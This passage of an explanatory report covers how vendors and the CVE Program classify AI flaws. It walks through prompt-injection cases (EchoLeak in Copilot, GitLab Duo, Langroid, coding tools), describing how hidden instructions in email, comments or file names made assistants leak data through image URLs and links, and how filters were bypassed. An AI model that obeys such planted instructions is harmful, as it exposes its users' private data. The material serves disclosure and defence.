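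Of the 264 vendors in the study, the largest group, 115, can receive reports but has published no position on AI flaws. The policy of one of these vendors, the code editor company Cursor, doesn't mention AI, yet Cursor has patched a flaw that let attackers run code through a prompt injection. For 49 vendors in this group, the bounty platform's form lets the reporter select a category of AI flaw, although the vendor has never said whether it accepts any. Only seven of the 264 vendors explicitly refuse all reports of AI flaws.

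A vendor may accept more than its policy mentions, as Cursor did. A vendor could also invite prompt injection reports in its policy and then reject most of them. Piao and colleagues could not have detected this, because they read policies and did not follow reports through to a decision.

Piao and colleagues' data ends in August 2025. Vendors were changing their policies often, and at least twenty companies made AI-related changes in 2024. Some of the earlier dates look doubtful. Piao and colleagues date Asana's acceptance of prompt injection to June 2020 in one passage and March 2020 in another, both about two years before the first use of the term that Willison reports.

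### How Microsoft separates security from content

Microsoft publishes the classification its security staff use to triage reports about AI systems. It defines prompt injection as injecting instructions that make the model produce unintended output "resulting in a specific security impact". The main examples are taking another user's data and performing privileged actions on another user's behalf. Severity depends mostly on the impact and partly on how easy the attack is.

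Finding A meets this definition in two ways, because the attacker obtained the user's file and had a message sent in the user's name. The cleverness of the email doesn't matter, since an equally clever one that only made the assistant's summary sound more cheerful would have no comparable impact.

Microsoft assesses harmful content separately, deciding whether each report is in scope for investigation but not rating its severity. The categories include hate speech, encouragement of self-harm, false information about elections, and weapons information that isn't readily available to the public. Staff consider how detailed the answer is, how available the information is elsewhere, and how the user interacted with the system. Microsoft calls this an emerging area and invites reports about harm to society.

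Finding B, in which a user jailbreaks the assistant into writing forbidden text, would go through the content process. Microsoft doesn't give content reports a severity rating, but that doesn't mean it considers the harm minor. Detailed instructions for a nerve agent would be worse than most leaked files. A product team that orders its repairs by severity can't place an unrated report in the queue, so someone has to decide separately how urgent it is.

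### What a failure needs to receive a CVE

The CVE Program delegates most of its decisions to CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs), organisations it has authorised to assign identifiers. Many CNAs are vendors that cover their own products, and others are researchers, bug bounty companies or national response teams. All CNAs must follow the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), whose current version, 4.2.0, took effect on 25 August 2026.

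Under these rules, a vulnerability is an instance of a weakness in a product that somebody can exploit to damage confidentiality, integrity or availability. CNAs shouldn't count behaviour with no security impact as a vulnerability. Security impact includes an attacker gaining access, a target becoming less available, or "another violation of security policy". A CNA with reasonable evidence of a vulnerability should assign an identifier if the product is within its scope and the vulnerability is or will become public.

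The rules mention artificial intelligence only once, in a clause that forbids CNAs from basing an assignment decision solely on the type of technology. A vendor therefore can't refuse an identifier just because the flaw involves a language model. The rules also set no minimum success rate, so an attack that works 24% of the time can qualify.

Finding A would probably qualify if the company sells the office assistant to others and the flaw becomes public. If the company built the assistant for its own staff and never released it, CNAs shouldn't assign an identifier, however serious the leak. CVEs are meant to inform people about flaws in products they might use, and nobody outside the company uses this one. The lack of a CVE is therefore poor evidence that a system is safe.

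Another rule affects how the red team should describe the flaw. CNAs shouldn't treat bypassing an "inherently imperfect" detection technique as a vulnerability unless the technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific vulnerability. Suppose the company uses a classifier to screen incoming mail for injected instructions. If the red team reports only that its email got past the classifier, this rule probably excludes the finding. The rule doesn't cover missing controls, so the team should report that the software sends confidential files to strangers without checking whether the user wanted that.

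The rules also help decide which product should get the identifier when many applications use the same model. If the shared component can be used securely, each vulnerable application gets its own identifier; otherwise, one identifier covers them all. For prompt injection, the choice depends on whether developers can build a secure application around a model that attackers can manipulate. In finding A, they plausibly can by limiting what the assistant may send, so the flaw belongs to the assistant rather than the model.

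A vendor that is a CNA gets the first chance to assign a CVE identifier to a flaw in its product. If it declines to assign one for a public flaw, or doesn't respond within 72 hours, a supervising organisation called a Root must decide whether a vulnerability exists. If the Root finds one, it must direct another CNA to assign the identifier. If the vendor acknowledges the flaw, other CNAs should accept its judgment. If a CNA still can't decide after a good-faith effort whether a flaw is a vulnerability, it should assign the identifier.

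Separate CVE Program guidance on using AI to assess software flaws takes a similar approach to impact. It advises against assigning an identifier when an attack needs an installation that the supplier doesn't support or that lacks real-world relevance to security.

The CVE Program has been slow to issue more specific guidance on flaws in AI products. In January 2025, its AI Working Group was drafting a document on when such flaws should receive identifiers, according to the minutes of the CVE Board (2025). On 1 October 2025, the group presented the Board with a draft playbook for organisations that release AI-enabled products. The draft covered prompt injection and deserialization bugs, in which loading a model file can run an attacker's code. The group stressed that most problems arise in applications rather than in the models. Board members were still discussing whether to publish the playbook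 as a white paper or a blog post, and wanted it to distinguish vulnerabilities more precisely from weaknesses and exploits. The revision history of the August 2026 rules lists no new rule on AI, so CNAs still have to apply the general definition.

### OpenAI's narrower policy

OpenAI is a CNA for its own products and published its assignment policy in November 2025 (OpenAI, 2025). The policy covers technical flaws that could reasonably compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of its systems, data or distributed software. It excludes what OpenAI calls model safety vulnerabilities, including jailbreaks and hallucinations. OpenAI directs people who find these to other channels.

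A flaw that is in scope may still not get a CVE. OpenAI generally assigns CVEs for software it distributes, such as a program that customers install, and generally doesn't for problems on its own servers. It also requires the flaw to be exploitable and important. The policy covers only flaws that surface outside OpenAI's standard internal security processes, so a flaw its own red team finds may never appear on the public CVE list.

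The distinction between distributed software and servers is practical. Customers learn from a CVE that they need to update software on their own machines, whereas OpenAI can fix its servers itself. But customers may still want to know that a server flaw exposed their data. The CVE Program's rules allow records for such flaws and provide a special tag for products that exist only as hosted services. An absolute refusal to cover cloud products would also seem to conflict with the rule against deciding by type of technology, although OpenAI's word "generally" allows exceptions.

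If OpenAI ran the assistant in finding A as a web service, it could accept the report, fix the flaw and pay the red team without creating a CVE, so a later search of the CVE list would not show the flaw. Accepting a finding as a vulnerability, paying for it and giving it a public identifier are separate decisions, and a red team should record each one.

### Extracting a system prompt

Organizations disagree on whether it is a vulnerability when a user's message makes a chat assistant print its hidden system prompt, even though they all care about security impact.

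Microsoft's vulnerability classification excludes extracting a service's system prompt by any method, but includes extracting another user's input. Excluding system prompt extraction makes sense if the prompt contains no secrets and no security control depends on keeping it hidden. Other vendors also exclude it, and Piao and colleagues mention prompt extraction among the exclusions that vendors added in 2023.

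OWASP lists hidden context exposure among its 2026 risks, although it tells developers to assume that outsiders can discover the prompt. Listing this risk is consistent with Microsoft's position if some developers ignore the advice and leave secrets in their prompts. Because the list ranks risks, OWASP can include this one without calling every exposed prompt a vulnerability.

VulnCheck, the CNA that assigned the 2026 CVE for the chat assistant in OpsTree REMS, classified the exposure of the assistant's hidden instructions as a vulnerability. It filed the record under CWE-1427 and rated the loss of confidentiality as low, with no effect on integrity or availability. In the description, VulnCheck mentions no exposed passwords or other users' data. The harm it describes is that the exposed instructions help an attacker write further injections, so it evidently treats the hidden wording as confidential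 in itself.

The CNA rules allow this reading. A developer who hides a prompt has arguably set an implicit policy that users shouldn't see it, and CNAs should assign an identifier when they can't reach a clear decision. But the description supports only a weak case for harm, because helping a future attack matters only if that attack can achieve something. The record's references include VulnCheck's advisory and a technical write-up with an exploit, but no security advisory from OpsTree, so they don't show whether the vendor agrees.

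Microsoft's position seems the better default, provided someone checks what the prompt contains. A user who reads the office assistant's prompt gains very little if it only tells the assistant to be polite and brief, but gains access to every file in the company's file store if it contains a token that opens the store. Microsoft states no exception for that case, though its staff would presumably treat the exposed token as a separate flaw. A red team can avoid much of the argument by reporting the prompt's contents and what an attacker could do with them.

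### Whether jailbreaks need identifiers of their own

Some researchers object to a system focused mostly on security impact. Piao and colleagues cite calls for standardised reporting of AI flaws and legal protection for the people who find them. One paper they cite, *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* by Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), extends disclosure to bias, validity and misuse. On this view, a harmful failure deserves a report, a response and a public record even if no attacker gained access to anything.

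Some evidence suggests that current policies miss common harms. Piao and colleagues examined about 320 public incidents that involved vendors in their sample. Discrimination and toxic content made up 26% of them and misinformation another 15%, but few vendors accept harmful output as a reportable flaw. The incidents come from a database that relies heavily on press coverage, so it probably overrepresents newsworthy harms. The categories also don't show how many incidents involved a jailbreak, since a model can produce false or abusive text without one.

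Researchers also have practical reasons to want a formal channel. One team told several companies about an attack that used invisible characters to disrupt their language software, but it received little response, and most of the companies didn't fix the problem at the time. Legal protection is uneven too. Of the policies that mention AI, 67% include a safe harbour clause, which gives researchers some protection if they follow the rules, compared with 18% of policies that don't mention AI. Someone who finds a jailbreak may therefore not know whether reporting it could lead to a legal threat.

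Zafran's *No CVE, No Problem*, a security vendor's blog post, argues for shared identifiers. When researchers describe the same AI flaw in different words, defenders have more trouble writing detections, preparing mitigations and setting repair deadlines. Zafran's example is data poisoning, but the argument also applies to jailbreaks. A company that buys access to a model has no standard way to ask whether the model's vendor has dealt with a particular jailbreak.

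NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* takes the opposing view that models should almost never receive CVEs. Before assigning one, NVIDIA would ask whether the model has failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property, and whether the problem is specific enough to that model that an identifier would help users fix it. NVIDIA answers no in almost every case, because any model that can be accessed without restriction is open to known families of attack. A CVE that only recorded this would give users nothing to act on, and labelling such behaviour a vulnerability, it argues, "dilutes the purpose of CVEs". Its one exception is a model deliberately poisoned in training, since users can identify and replace that file.

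NVIDIA compares the model to a database under SQL injection. The database correctly runs the commands it receives, and the application is at fault for letting an attacker write them. The comparison works well for finding A, where the application could have blocked the message, but less well for a jailbreak. NVIDIA attributes jailbreaks to the application too, for not detecting or limiting hostile prompts. But if the application had a filter and the user got past it, the CVE rule on imperfect detection would usually exclude the bypass. The jailbreak would then not count as a vulnerability in either the model or the application.

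NVIDIA's second question is also harder to answer than it seems. Customers could use an identifier to avoid a model version that is vulnerable to a jailbreak if the vendor's next version resists it, but they would be falsely reassured if slight rewording made the jailbreak work again. Piao and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying that such problems are poorly suited to bug bounties because they "are not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly". Anthropic is more optimistic and has expanded its own bounty programme in the hope that more attention will improve safeguards.

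Much of the disagreement is about whether a vendor's content rules count as a security policy. If they do, any jailbreak violates one, and the CVE definition could cover it. The usual reading is narrower. Piao and colleagues point out that a spell-checker will correct abusive text, yet nobody could submit that as a bug. People expect more of a chatbot's content, but that expectation alone doesn't make a bad answer a security breach.

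On the narrower reading, finding B shouldn't receive a CVE because it has no security impact, however harmful the forbidden text is. The vendor should still decide how urgently to respond based on that harm.

The advocates' main demands don't require a CVE. The vendor could accept finding B through a safety channel, give it a reference number, protect the red team from legal action and tell customers which model versions are affected. Other companies that use the same model would learn about the jailbreak, and the CVE Program wouldn't have to broaden what it counts as a vulnerability. This works only if someone is responsible for the safety channel and publishes what comes through it. Some vendors offer only a dedicated email address, which doesn't guarantee either.

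Finding B could become a security finding if the product changed. Suppose the company gives the assistant a tool that runs code on its server, and the same jailbreak makes the assistant write and run a program that reads other employees' mail. The user would then have gained unauthorized access. Several vendors' policies generally exclude jailbreaks and prompt injections but accept those that let an attacker run code.

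## Case reports that follow a flaw from prompt to patch

People who find a flaw often publish the details once the vendor has fixed it. Each case report follows one failure in a real product from the attacker's text to the fix. The cases below come from an office assistant, a programming assistant, a framework for building agents and several AI coding tools.

### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

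Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their mail, files, internal websites and chat history. Outsiders can't use it, but they can send email to people who do. In January 2025 Aim Labs, Aim Security's research group, worked out how to steal data from Copilot with a single email and reported the flaw to Microsoft. The group named it EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711). *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025), by the group's head, gives the finders' account.

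EchoLeak is close to finding A, except that Copilot couldn't send email on its own. The attacker therefore had to get the data out through Copilot's reply:

1. An outsider sends an employee an email that contains instructions for the assistant, worded as an ordinary request to the reader.
2. The employee later asks Copilot a question, and Copilot's search retrieves the email along with internal material.
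3. The model follows the instructions and writes sensitive details from its context into the web address of an image in its reply.
4. The employee's browser loads the image automatically, and the request carries those details to the attacker's server.

Ravia calls this a zero-click attack because the employee doesn't have to click anything. It still depends on the employee asking a question that makes Copilot retrieve the email. Ravia's team made retrieval more likely by covering many workplace topics in one long email. He reports that this worked for questions on various topics but gives no success rate.

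Microsoft already had defences. A classifier screened incoming text for injected instructions, but it missed this email, which never mentioned an AI assistant. A filter removed outside links from Copilot's replies, but it didn't recognise every valid way of writing a link. The browser also followed a content security policy, which listed the sites from which a page could load images. The list didn't include the attacker's server, but it did include a Microsoft service that would fetch an outside address on request.

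Microsoft (2025) divides defences against injection into probabilistic ones, which make an attack less likely to succeed, and deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack fails. The classifier is probabilistic. The link filter and the browser policy are ordinary software with deterministic rules. They failed because those rules didn't cover every route, and an attacker can use a missed route every time.

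Ravia calls this boundary crossing an "LLM scope violation", meaning that instructions from an untrusted source make the model use trusted data without the user's explicit consent. He compares Copilot to a confused deputy, a program with high privileges that a less privileged program uses to reach protected files. He wants a separate name for this kind of injection because distinguishing stack overflows from other buffer overflows, a family of memory errors, helped engineers build a defence for that case.

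His definition depends on consent, which is hard for software to detect. A colleague's email asking for the latest project figures also directs the reader, and perhaps the reader's assistant, to internal data. The difference is whether the employee wanted Copilot to act on the email, and Copilot had no record of that.

The attack could have exposed anything in Copilot's context, including the chat history and the files it had retrieved. Ravia reports that Microsoft confirmed the flaw affected no customers. The US cybersecurity agency CISA also listed no known exploitation three days after publication, according to the copy of the CVE record in the vulnerability database GCVE (2025). Microsoft scored the flaw at 9.3 out of 10.

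In the academic case study *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) exaggerate when they call this the first known use of prompt injection to steal data from an AI system in production. The only known thefts were the researchers' own demonstrations, and a bug hunter had shown a similar leak in GitLab's assistant ten months earlier. Ravia makes a narrower claim that is easier to defend. He calls EchoLeak the first zero-click flaw in a widely used generative AI product that depended on no particular user behaviour.

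Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers by May 2025, and customers had nothing to install. Neither the CVE record nor Ravia describes the repair. Reddy and Gujral mention changes that are system-level fixes, if their account is right. They write that the patches "reportedly" let Copilot block outside communication in certain contexts, and that recent changes strip some kinds of links and embedded images from incoming external content.

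Reddy and Gujral recommend a "hard separation" between trusted and untrusted text, which they believe could have blocked the attack. They describe putting tags around outside text and telling the model not to obey anything between them. The separation holds only when the model follows that instruction, and Microsoft classes its own similar technique, Spotlighting, as probabilistic.

Customers may have had more control than Ravia suggests when he writes that, to his team's knowledge, no administrator's setting could have prevented the attack. Microsoft lets administrators label sensitive files and stop Copilot from summarising them. Labels wouldn't have kept the email out, but they would probably have reduced what the attacker could steal.

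### Three leaks from GitLab Duo

GitLab hosts software projects. Developers use it to record bugs and tasks as issues, which can be public or private, and to propose code changes as merge requests. Its assistant, GitLab Duo, can read whatever its user can read.

*Prompt injection in combination with markdown links in Duo Chat* (joaxcar, 2024), a bug hunter's report from March 2024, describes how an attacker could make Duo Chat leak a private issue. The attacker posts a comment with hidden instructions on a public issue, and a developer then asks Duo Chat about that issue. The model follows the hidden instructions, opens a private issue that the developer has permission to read, and puts its contents into the address of a harmless-looking link. If the developer clicks the link, the contents reach the attacker's website.

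The injections worked about one time in three, so joaxcar told GitLab's staff to reproduce the flaw by clearing the chat and starting again until the link appeared. GitLab accepted the report, although some other vendors exclude AI flaws that testers can't reproduce consistently. MITRE's CVE record, *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting in GitLab* (2025), shows that GitLab reserved CVE-2024-3303 within three weeks.

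joaxcar divided the report into two problems. The model treated a stranger's comment as part of its instructions, which joaxcar thought would be hard to fix. The chat window also displayed links to any website, which was much easier. GitLab could stop displaying links that hide their destination, allow only links to a list of approved domains, or warn users before they leave the site. All of these would work after the model had produced its reply, whatever the comment had made it write.

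GitLab (2025) released a patch on 12 February 2025, almost eleven months after the report. Its advisory calls the flaw "mitigated" without giving details, but a change in GitLab's public code is probably the fix. The change cleans up links in the Duo Chat window before the browser displays them and, according to GitLab's notes on the code, exempts links to GitLab's documentation and the customer's own GitLab site. This is almost exactly joaxcar's second suggestion, and the connection to CVE-2024-3303 is inferred from that match.

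On the model's side, GitLab's documentation also describes prompts that isolate untrusted content and a gateway that detects injection attempts and logs or blocks them. The link rule is useful when those measures fail.

On the day of the February patch, the security company Legit Security told GitLab about another leak. *Remote Prompt Injection in GitLab Duo Leads to Source Code Theft* explains that an attacker could hide instructions in a merge request, a commit message (a developer's note on a change) or the source code itself. This time nobody had to click anything, because the chat window would display an image from an outside site. As in EchoLeak, the browser's request for the image carried the stolen data, which here was private source code.

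GitLab then stopped Duo from displaying images and forms that point to domains outside gitlab.com. Legit Security reports that GitLab also fixed the prompt injection, but does not explain how.

The third leak didn't need an outside website. *Invisible Prompt Injection Can Manipulate GitlabDuo Review for Merge Request* (rogerace, June 2025) reported that a hidden comment could change how Duo reviewed a merge request. When a merge request referred to a confidential issue, the comment told Duo to look up the issue's title and include it in the review. When an authorised developer asked for the review, Duo would post it, and in a public project anyone could read it. In rogerace's repeated tests, Duo didn't reveal the title without the injection.

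A list of trusted domains can't prevent this leak, because the title never leaves GitLab. Duo read with the developer's access rights and wrote a public review without checking whether the public was allowed to see the information. A complete fix would probably limit Duo to publicly visible information when it writes a public review. eSecurity Planet's *Multiple GitLab Vulnerabilities Allow Prompt Injection and Data Theft* covers a later GitLab security release that addressed what appears to be this flaw.

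rogerace had reported the method of hiding comments before, and GitLab closed that report as merely informative. rogerace considers the decision fair, since at the time the method only made text invisible. It became useful to an attacker once Duo began to act on text that developers couldn't see. A red team should therefore keep a record of harmless-looking flaws and look at them again when the product gains an AI feature.

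### Model output that runs as code

In EchoLeak and the first two GitLab leaks, the model's output was dangerous because a browser displayed it. Langroid, an open-source framework for building agents, evaluated model output as code.

*Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (Ma, Rong and colleagues, 2026) describes CVE-2025-46725, a flaw in Langroid. One of Langroid's agents writes a query plan that can include a calculation on a table of data. Langroid passed that calculation to `pandas.eval()`, a function in a Python data library that evaluates text as an expression. An attacker who got the model to write a malicious expression might have been able to run commands on the machine hosting the agent.

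The boundary is between text a model produced and an interpreter that runs with the server's rights. Someone who can run commands there may be able to read data, change it and shut the service down, so confidentiality, integrity and availability are all at risk. The attack doesn't require the agent to have a tool for reading files or sending mail, so removing such tools would leave the flaw in place. Training the model to recognise malicious expressions would also leave it in place, because the evaluator would still run any that got through. A dependable fix has to change what the software will evaluate, or isolate the evaluator so that a malicious expression can do little damage.

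Ma and colleagues distinguish flaws like this one, where the attack can't work without the model, from ordinary bugs in AI software. Their example of an ordinary bug is CVE-2024-11394 in Transformers, a widely used library for running models. A tampered model file could run an attacker's code while the library was loading it, before the model produced any output. A search for AI vulnerabilities would turn up both flaws, but a red team that tests a product by sending it prompts could discover only the one in Langroid.

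### Injections in coding tools

AI coding tools read whole projects, including files that strangers wrote, and many can edit files or run commands on the developer's machine. Windsurf, an AI code editor, added file names to the prompt, and its model followed instructions written in them, so a developer who read the contents of every file could still miss an attack. The security company Tenable published this flaw in October 2025 as CVE-2025-36730, which is filed under CWE-1427.

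The Windsurf record lists one affected version, 1.10.7, but no fixed version. Its only reference is Tenable's own notice, so the record doesn't show whether Windsurf changed the model, the editor or neither.

Salesforce published three records of its own in November 2025 for prompt injection flaws in two coding products. Two of the flaws led to code injection, and the third let an attacker change configuration files. Each record gives the version that fixes the flaw, but none describes the change or where the attacker's text entered.

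The record for the configuration flaw, CVE-2025-64318, is also inconsistent. Its description and main version list mark everything before 1.12.1 as vulnerable, but a second, machine-readable list stops at 1.11.6. A scanner that relied on the second list would report a vulnerable copy of version 1.12.0 as safe.

The 2026 flaw in DeepSeek-Reasonix, where injected text in an AGENTS.md file led to command execution, is harder to repair than Windsurf's. A file name is data, so an editor can ignore any instructions in it without losing functionality. But developers write AGENTS.md files to instruct coding agents, so an agent that ignored them would lose a useful feature. The software instead has to determine whether the project the file came from is trusted, and which commands the agent may run before the developer has decided whether to trust it.

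### How catalogues classify these cases

The table applies the mapping questions used for finding A to the best-documented cases, with OWASP's 2026 numbers.

| Flaw | Where the text entered | Boundary crossed | OWASP entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Email from an outsider | From Copilot's context to an outside server | LLM01, LLM02, LLM10 |
| GitLab, private issue | Comment on a public issue | From a private issue to an outside website | LLM01, LLM02, LLM03, LLM10 |
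| GitLab, source code | Merge request, commit message or code | From a private project to an outside website | LLM01, LLM02, LLM03, LLM10 |
| GitLab, public review | Comment on a merge request | From a confidential issue to a public page | LLM01, LLM02, LLM03 |
| Langroid | Text that influences the agent's query | From model output to a code evaluator | LLM01, LLM10 |

OWASP ranks improper output handling (LLM10) last, but it applies to four of these five flaws. It is also the most useful entry for repairing them, because it points developers to the chat window or the code evaluator.

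The finders' own labels are harder to use. Ravia assigns EchoLeak to LLM01, LLM02 and LLM04 without naming an edition of the list. LLM02 meant insecure output handling in the 2023 edition, which Reddy and Gujral use, and sensitive information disclosure in the 2025 edition. Either meaning would suit EchoLeak, so a reader can't tell which he meant. Legit Security names the 2025 edition but assigns its trick of hiding text to LLM08, which fits poorly because it covers weaknesses in search indexes.

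Weakness labels vary as well. GitLab filed its private-issue flaw under CWE-1427, the entry for prompt injection. EchoLeak was first listed under CWE-77, the entry for command injection, as shown in *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a page from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE. Its record now cites CWE-74, a general entry for injection. A search for CWE-1427 would therefore find GitLab's flaw and miss EchoLeak, although in both cases an outsider's text made an assistant leak private data.

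In ATLAS, EchoLeak fits indirect prompt injection (AML.T0051.001) well. It doesn't fit AML.T0086, the technique for the data theft in finding A, because the data left when the browser displayed Copilot's reply, not through a tool call.

Reddy and Gujral also map each step of EchoLeak to the security controls in NIST SP 800-53, a catalogue that US federal agencies use. For every step that carried data out, they list AC-4, which governs how information may flow, and SC-7, which protects a system's outer boundary. For the step where Copilot retrieved the email, they list AC-6, least privilege. These controls are easier for an engineer to turn into repairs than the attack names are, because each control describes something the software should have enforced.

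### Where vendors made the repairs

The fixes that GitLab made public, and those that Reddy and Gujral report for Copilot, mostly limit what data can leave through the model's reply. These are system-level fixes, so they still protect the data when the model follows the attacker's instructions.

This approach is weak because an attacker can look for another way to get data out. GitLab had to deal with links, then images, then Duo's own public comments. EchoLeak's finders moved from links to images and then to a Microsoft service that the browser trusted, all within one attack. Microsoft says that when it receives a report, it also looks for variants and tries to block the whole class. EchoLeak shows how difficult that is, since Copilot already had rules on outside links and images.

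Finding A has the same problem. If the company stops `send_email` from sending files to unknown addresses, an attacker could send a new email telling the assistant to put the file's contents in an image URL instead. That could leak the contents if the assistant's display loads images from outside sites. The retest should therefore cover every way the assistant's output can reach someone else, including links, images, shared documents and comments.

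A fix that acts earlier would block more of the routes by which data could leave. The company could prevent the assistant from calling `search_files` while it summarises mail from strangers, so that the file never entered the context. This would make the assistant less convenient, because a user might reasonably ask for a summary that compares a customer's email with last year's contract.

Ma and colleagues tested how hard such repairs are for AI systems that write patches. They paired five repair agents with four models and gave all 20 combinations flaws like Langroid's, where the attack depends on the model. A successful patch had to block several versions of the attack and keep the software's normal functions working. On average, first attempts succeeded 10.8% less often than they did on conventional flaws.

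Sixteen of the 20 combinations repaired nothing in at least one category of flaw. That is weaker evidence than it sounds because the categories are small. Unsafe display of model output, which covers flaws like GitLab's, has only four cases. A more informative result is that, on average, 72.3% of the patches passed only the security tests or only the functional tests, so they either broke the product or left the hole open. Human developers face the same trade-off, though the experiment doesn't show that they have the same trouble with it.

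Red teams can use the test method too. Because a model's output varies, Ma and colleagues fed the software fixed examples of dangerous output instead of waiting for a model to produce them. A team could retest finding A the same way, by sending the mail software a forbidden `send_email` request directly. One run would show whether the software blocks that request, but the team would still need full runs with the original email to see whether the model gets around the block another way.

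### What finders and vendors leave out

People who find flaws publish attacks that worked, and they prefer new ones. joaxcar gives a rough success rate, but Ravia and Legit Security don't, and none of them compares the product with others that resisted the same attack. The reports show that a flaw existed and how its parts fitted together, but not how likely an attack is to succeed against a typical assistant.

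The accounts also depend on people with something to sell. Ravia ends his by recommending guardrails that his company developed, and Legit Security invites readers to book a demonstration of its product. Both companies have a reason to emphasise novelty and danger, though this doesn't make the technical details doubtful, especially since the vendors accepted the flaws. The two accounts of EchoLeak are also not independent, because Reddy and Gujral take the steps of the attack from Aim Labs.

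Vendors control most of the evidence about harm and repair. Only Microsoft has the logs that could show whether anyone used EchoLeak against its customers. GitLab publishes the details of each vulnerability 30 days after the patch, and outsiders can read the code of its chat window. The pattern in the repairs may look stronger than it is, because outsiders can see a change to a chat window's code, but a vendor can retrain a model or adjust a classifier without their noticing. Microsoft and GitLab both describe measures of that kind and may have strengthened them when they made the visible repairs.

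Microsoft's 2026 public advisory for a later Copilot flaw, CVE-2026-42824, gives little detail. It describes a command injection that let an unauthorised attacker disclose information over a network, in almost the same words Microsoft used for EchoLeak. Microsoft adds that it has "fully mitigated" the flaw and published the CVE for transparency. A customer can't tell from this whether the attacker found a new way to get data out or reopened an old one.

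## What counts of vulnerabilities and incidents show

Several groups have sorted large numbers of records from public databases to learn which kinds of flaw are common, which case reports can't show. Their results differ a great deal, in large part because they counted different things. In one count, half of the flaws that involve a language model are critical, and in another none are. Prompt injection, which practitioners rank as the top risk, drops out of the top ten when OWASP ranks risks by recorded incidents alone.

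### Flaws that need a model

Ma and colleagues started from the 230 open-source components listed on huntr, a bug bounty platform for AI software. They searched for those components in the affected-product fields of the US National Vulnerability Database, GitHub's advisory database and OSV, which covers open-source software. Removing duplicates left 2,888 records. Five reviewers, each with more than three years' experience of analysing vulnerabilities, labelled every record independently and settled their disagreements by discussion. The paper doesn't report how often they disagreed.

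The reviewers looked for flaws that, like Langroid's, need a model. The paper calls these "LLM-in-the-loop" vulnerabilities. The reviewers traced each attack from the attacker's input to the operation that did the damage. A model can take part by writing code or a query that other software runs, by choosing a tool or its arguments, or by producing output that software displays or parses unsafely. The reviewers left out a flaw when there was too little evidence to decide.

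Only 41 of the 2,888 records (1.4%) met the definition. Another 75 described flaws that were in LLM software but needed no model, such as a file-handling bug in the chat interface Open WebUI that attackers could reach through ordinary requests. The reviewers judged the other 2,772 unrelated to LLMs, although all of them came from software on a list of AI components. The basis for separating the 75 from the 2,772 is less clear, since both groups consist of conventional bugs. In an earlier dataset, a similar proportion of flaws needed a model (11 of 1,229), but some of the same researchers built it, so it isn't an independent check.

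Using the full 2,888 as a measure of prompt injection would therefore overstate it about seventyfold. The 41 flaws fall into five categories. The last column of the table totals results from the repair experiment described below.

| How the model takes part | Flaws | Successful repair attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Software runs code or an expression that the model wrote | 20 | 135 of 400 (34%) |
| A database runs a query that the model wrote | 7 | 16 of 132 (12%) |
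| The model chooses a tool or its arguments | 7 | 12 of 116 (10%) |
| Software displays the model's output unsafely | 4 | 5 of 64 (8%) |
| Software parses or routes the model's output unsafely | 3 | 33 of 60 (55%) |

Finding A belongs in the row on tools, and Langroid's flaw belongs in the row on code. Only about a sixth of the sample resembles finding A, but this is weak evidence about office assistants because the sample consists of open-source components and includes no hosted products like Microsoft 365 Copilot.

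Injection weaknesses (code, SQL, command and general injection) account for 27 of the 41 flaws (65.9%). The other 75 flaws look more like those in conventional software, with many cases of path traversal, cross-site scripting and resource exhaustion. Some of this concentration follows from the definition, because an attack that has to pass through a model's output and end in something dangerous will often end in software that runs the output. A red team with the source code can still use the pattern by searching for every place where model output reaches an evaluator or a database and starting its tests there.

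Databases rate 21 of the 41 flaws (51.2%) as critical. The paper also claims that this share is higher than for other flaws, but its abstract and body give different figures for the gap, so only the direction is usable. The 51.2% depends on the mix of flaws in the sample. About half of them let an attacker run code, which usually earns a high rating, and a sample of text leaks from chat assistants would probably have lower ratings.

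### Why so many patches failed

In the repair experiment by Ma and colleagues, the 20 combinations of agent and model repaired an average of 25.8% of the 41 flaws and about 36.6% of the 75 that needed no model. All 20 did worse on the first group, though the gap varied widely. OpenHands repaired 41% of the first group and 60% of the second when running DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and 54% and 56% when running GPT-5.2-Codex, the most successful combination. Newer models may well do better.

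A regression tested whether something else explained the gap. The odds of a successful repair (successes divided by failures) were 0.58 times as high when the flaw needed a model, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.35 to 0.96. The ratio barely changed after adjusting for agent, programming language, severity or year one at a time, but it rose to 0.78 after adjusting for all of them together. The paper gives no interval for that figure, so it's uncertain how much of the gap is real. Flaws that needed a model do seem to require larger repairs, since the developers' own patches for them changed a median of 43 lines, compared with 14 for the 75 flaws.

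The 20 combinations made 772 attempts to patch the 41 flaws, and 201 succeeded. In 219 attempts, the patch kept the software working but left at least one version of the attack open. The paper calls these "security only" failures, meaning that the patches failed only the security tests. In another 120 attempts, the patch stopped the attacks but broke a normal function.

Together, these 339 patches are the 72.3% that, according to the paper, passed only one kind of test. That is their share of the 469 failed attempts that produced a patch. They make up about half of all patches when successful ones are included.

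One of the failures involved LlamaIndex, a framework for connecting models to data. A model wrote SQL that a SQLite database then ran, and an attacker could use the command `ATTACH DATABASE` to create files. The repair agent's fix rejected queries containing certain dangerous words, so it also rejected harmless queries that used a name like "attach". LlamaIndex's developers instead used a SQLite feature that blocks the action itself, however the query is worded, and still allows ordinary reads.

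The other failed patch was for ChuanhuChatGPT, a chat interface that displayed HTML from the model without cleaning it. The repair agent's patch cleaned messages on the usual route to the screen and blocked three versions of the attack, but a message that arrived already wrapped in HTML took another route and got through. The developers' fix cleaned messages at the last step before display, which every message has to pass through.

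Both agents worked on the text itself, while both developers worked on the point where it could do damage. For finding A, the agents' approach would mean filtering incoming mail for suspicious phrases, and the developers' approach would mean checking the `send_email` call. The experiment supports the developers' approach only indirectly, because Ma and colleagues analysed two failures closely and did not compare the two approaches across all 41 flaws.

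### OWASP's vote and its incident data

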